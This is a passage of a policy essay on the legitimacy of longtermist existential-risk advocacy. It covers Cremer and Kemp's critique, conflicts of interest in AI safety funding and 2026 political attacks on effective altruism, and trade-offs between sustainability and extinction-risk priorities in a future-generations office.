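Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at two of the leading centres for existential-risk research, in Oxford and Cambridge, when they published an attack on their field's dominant ideas. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, call these ideas the "techno-utopian approach". It combines three beliefs:

- transhumanism, which holds that there is value in using technology to move beyond human biology
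- total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest possible sum of wellbeing and so favours creating more happy people
- strong longtermism, which in some situations requires whatever is expected to be best for the very long run

Few people hold all three. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They consider it undemocratic to let such a small group decide which risks humanity should take. They also point out that the field relied heavily on very rich donors and that its influence was growing. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had referred to Ord and existential risks, and a report by the UN Secretary-General had also referred to existential risks.

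Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular moral view may still be right. They also think studying global catastrophes is vital, and accept that almost everyone would agree extinction is bad. Their objection applies mainly to claims about what humanity's "potential" is and how much living people should sacrifice for it. It is therefore a weak objection to requiring companies to test dangerous models, which 86% of Americans would probably welcome. It is a much stronger objection to an official who claimed to know what people in the year 3000 would want.

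Some of their evidence is now out of date. They criticised *Future Proof* for proposing research into aligned AI instead of delaying or stopping dangerous development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. By then, several industry leaders were also asking for a slower pace.

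Cremer and Kemp's warning about emergency powers has held up better. Governments often use fear to escape normal limits, and extinction is the greatest threat they could invoke. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and parts of it still supported mass surveillance two decades later. The nuclear threat led the country to give the president sole power to order a launch. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died under governments that used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. An advocate for future people who convinced ministers that AI might soon kill everyone could give them an excuse to build a surveillance state that later generations could not escape.

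They propose letting a wider range of people decide, through public deliberation as well as surveys. An advocate's office could ask a randomly chosen assembly how much risk is acceptable and which freedoms a safety law must leave alone. The EU's citizens' panel has shown that ordinary people will bring up limits on AI when given the chance. An assembly could not estimate the risk, but it could decide how much to accept, because that is not a technical question.

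### Who pays for the warnings

Journalists have raised a related objection about money. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of AI safety within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find out how to do the most good. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, founded the organization. According to Fortune (2023), a Politico investigation found that it was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress's attention to distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain companies immediately.

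Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, disputed this account. He said that the funder was separate from Horizon, which ran the fellowship, and denied that it helped to select, train or place the fellows. The New American, a conservative magazine, published his reply alongside another criticism, from the researcher Deborah Raji, who argued that a licensing system for AI would protect the large companies in the funder's network from competition. Even if a funder does not pick the fellows, it can influence policy by deciding which subjects get them. Raji's concern is also reasonable, but it is about how licences are designed, and exempting small and harmless models would address much of it.

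The attacks became more partisan in September 2026. Mizell (2026) reported in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* that Coefficient Giving was considering a $1 billion effort on AI. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) traced groups that warn about AI to backers allied with Anthropic, an AI developer. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

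*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the campaign as an attempt to discredit wider worry about AI before it leads to legislation. If so, it had not worked by late September, when a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Effective altruism is still easy to attack. In a 2024 survey, 70% of its members were left-leaning, 69% were male and 75% were white, and their average age was 32. Scribner notes that Anthropic's early staff and funders had close ties to the movement, although neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei, who run the company, has identified as an effective altruist.

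The most serious conflict of interest concerns where future money may come from. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of donations depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public. Donors would then have more to give to safety groups if the companies those groups criticise did well. Readers should know who paid for the groups' warnings, although the funding doesn't make the warnings false, any more than a company's profits make its reassurances false. The same goes for philosophers' arguments, including Shulman and Thornley's argument that longtermism is mostly unnecessary here. The 2024 working paper of their chapter lists Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy.

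Shulman and Thornley have a partial answer to both legitimacy objections. They acknowledge that people may fear what longtermists would do with unaccountable power. They therefore argue that longtermists should commit in advance to asking only for what citizens are willing to fund for their own safety and out of concern for others. This promise would be more believable if the law imposed it on an office that relied on public money, published its contacts with donors and recruited its staff in open competition.

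### Sustainability and survival in one office

Sustainability advocates and longtermists both talk about future generations, but they can disagree about what counts as success. If humanity lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without any major advance in technology, most environmentalists would be delighted. But Cremer and Kemp point out that this future would count as an existential catastrophe under an early and influential definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, because humanity would never reach "technological maturity", a state of near-complete control over nature. Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, is looser, but he also warns against a world that gives up technological progress altogether.

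Sustainability advocates and longtermists disagree first about economic growth. A sustainability advocate may accept a smaller economy to protect rivers and soil. A longtermist may see growth as the way to pay for vaccines, asteroid defences and eventually settlements in space, and worry that a stagnant society would remain exposed to danger. On AI, both might still support a pause on new data centres, the sustainability advocate to save water and the longtermist to slow dangerous training. They would disagree about a public supercomputer for AI safety research, which would use a lot of electricity to produce knowledge that might prevent a disaster.

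They also differ on how to treat small probabilities. Bostrom calculated that, if there is even a 1% chance of 10<sup>54</sup> future people, a minuscule cut in the risk of extinction is worth more than saving a billion lives today. By that logic, cleaning up a polluted river would never be the top priority. Cremer and Kemp compare this to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems worth more than the wallet. They suggest a simple threshold of plausibility to keep such claims from taking up everyone's attention.

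An office serving both causes could use a threshold of that kind, such as taking up any danger with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance per decade of killing billions of people. AI would just qualify even if its risk were a tenth of Ord's estimate, while a physics accident with a one-in-a-trillion chance would not. The threshold would be arbitrary and people would dispute the estimates, but staff could explain the rule to a farmer who asked why the office was working on AI instead of soil.

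The office would still have to divide its money. With £1 million for research, it could almost certainly help some people in 2060 by studying groundwater. The same sum spent on containing advanced AI would probably achieve nothing, but would have a small chance of helping to save everybody. Some work serves both aims. Shulman and Thornley note that climate change makes other catastrophes more likely, for instance by increasing conflict between countries. But a specialist in river basins cannot also test AI models, and an office that became known for predicting extinction might lose the support of farmers and councils.

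If the law let commissioners choose their priorities, they would probably favour problems that their staff understand and voters complain about, as the Welsh office has done with food. A legislature that wanted the same office to work on extreme risk as well would have to set aside posts and money for it, and accept that problems such as groundwater would get less.
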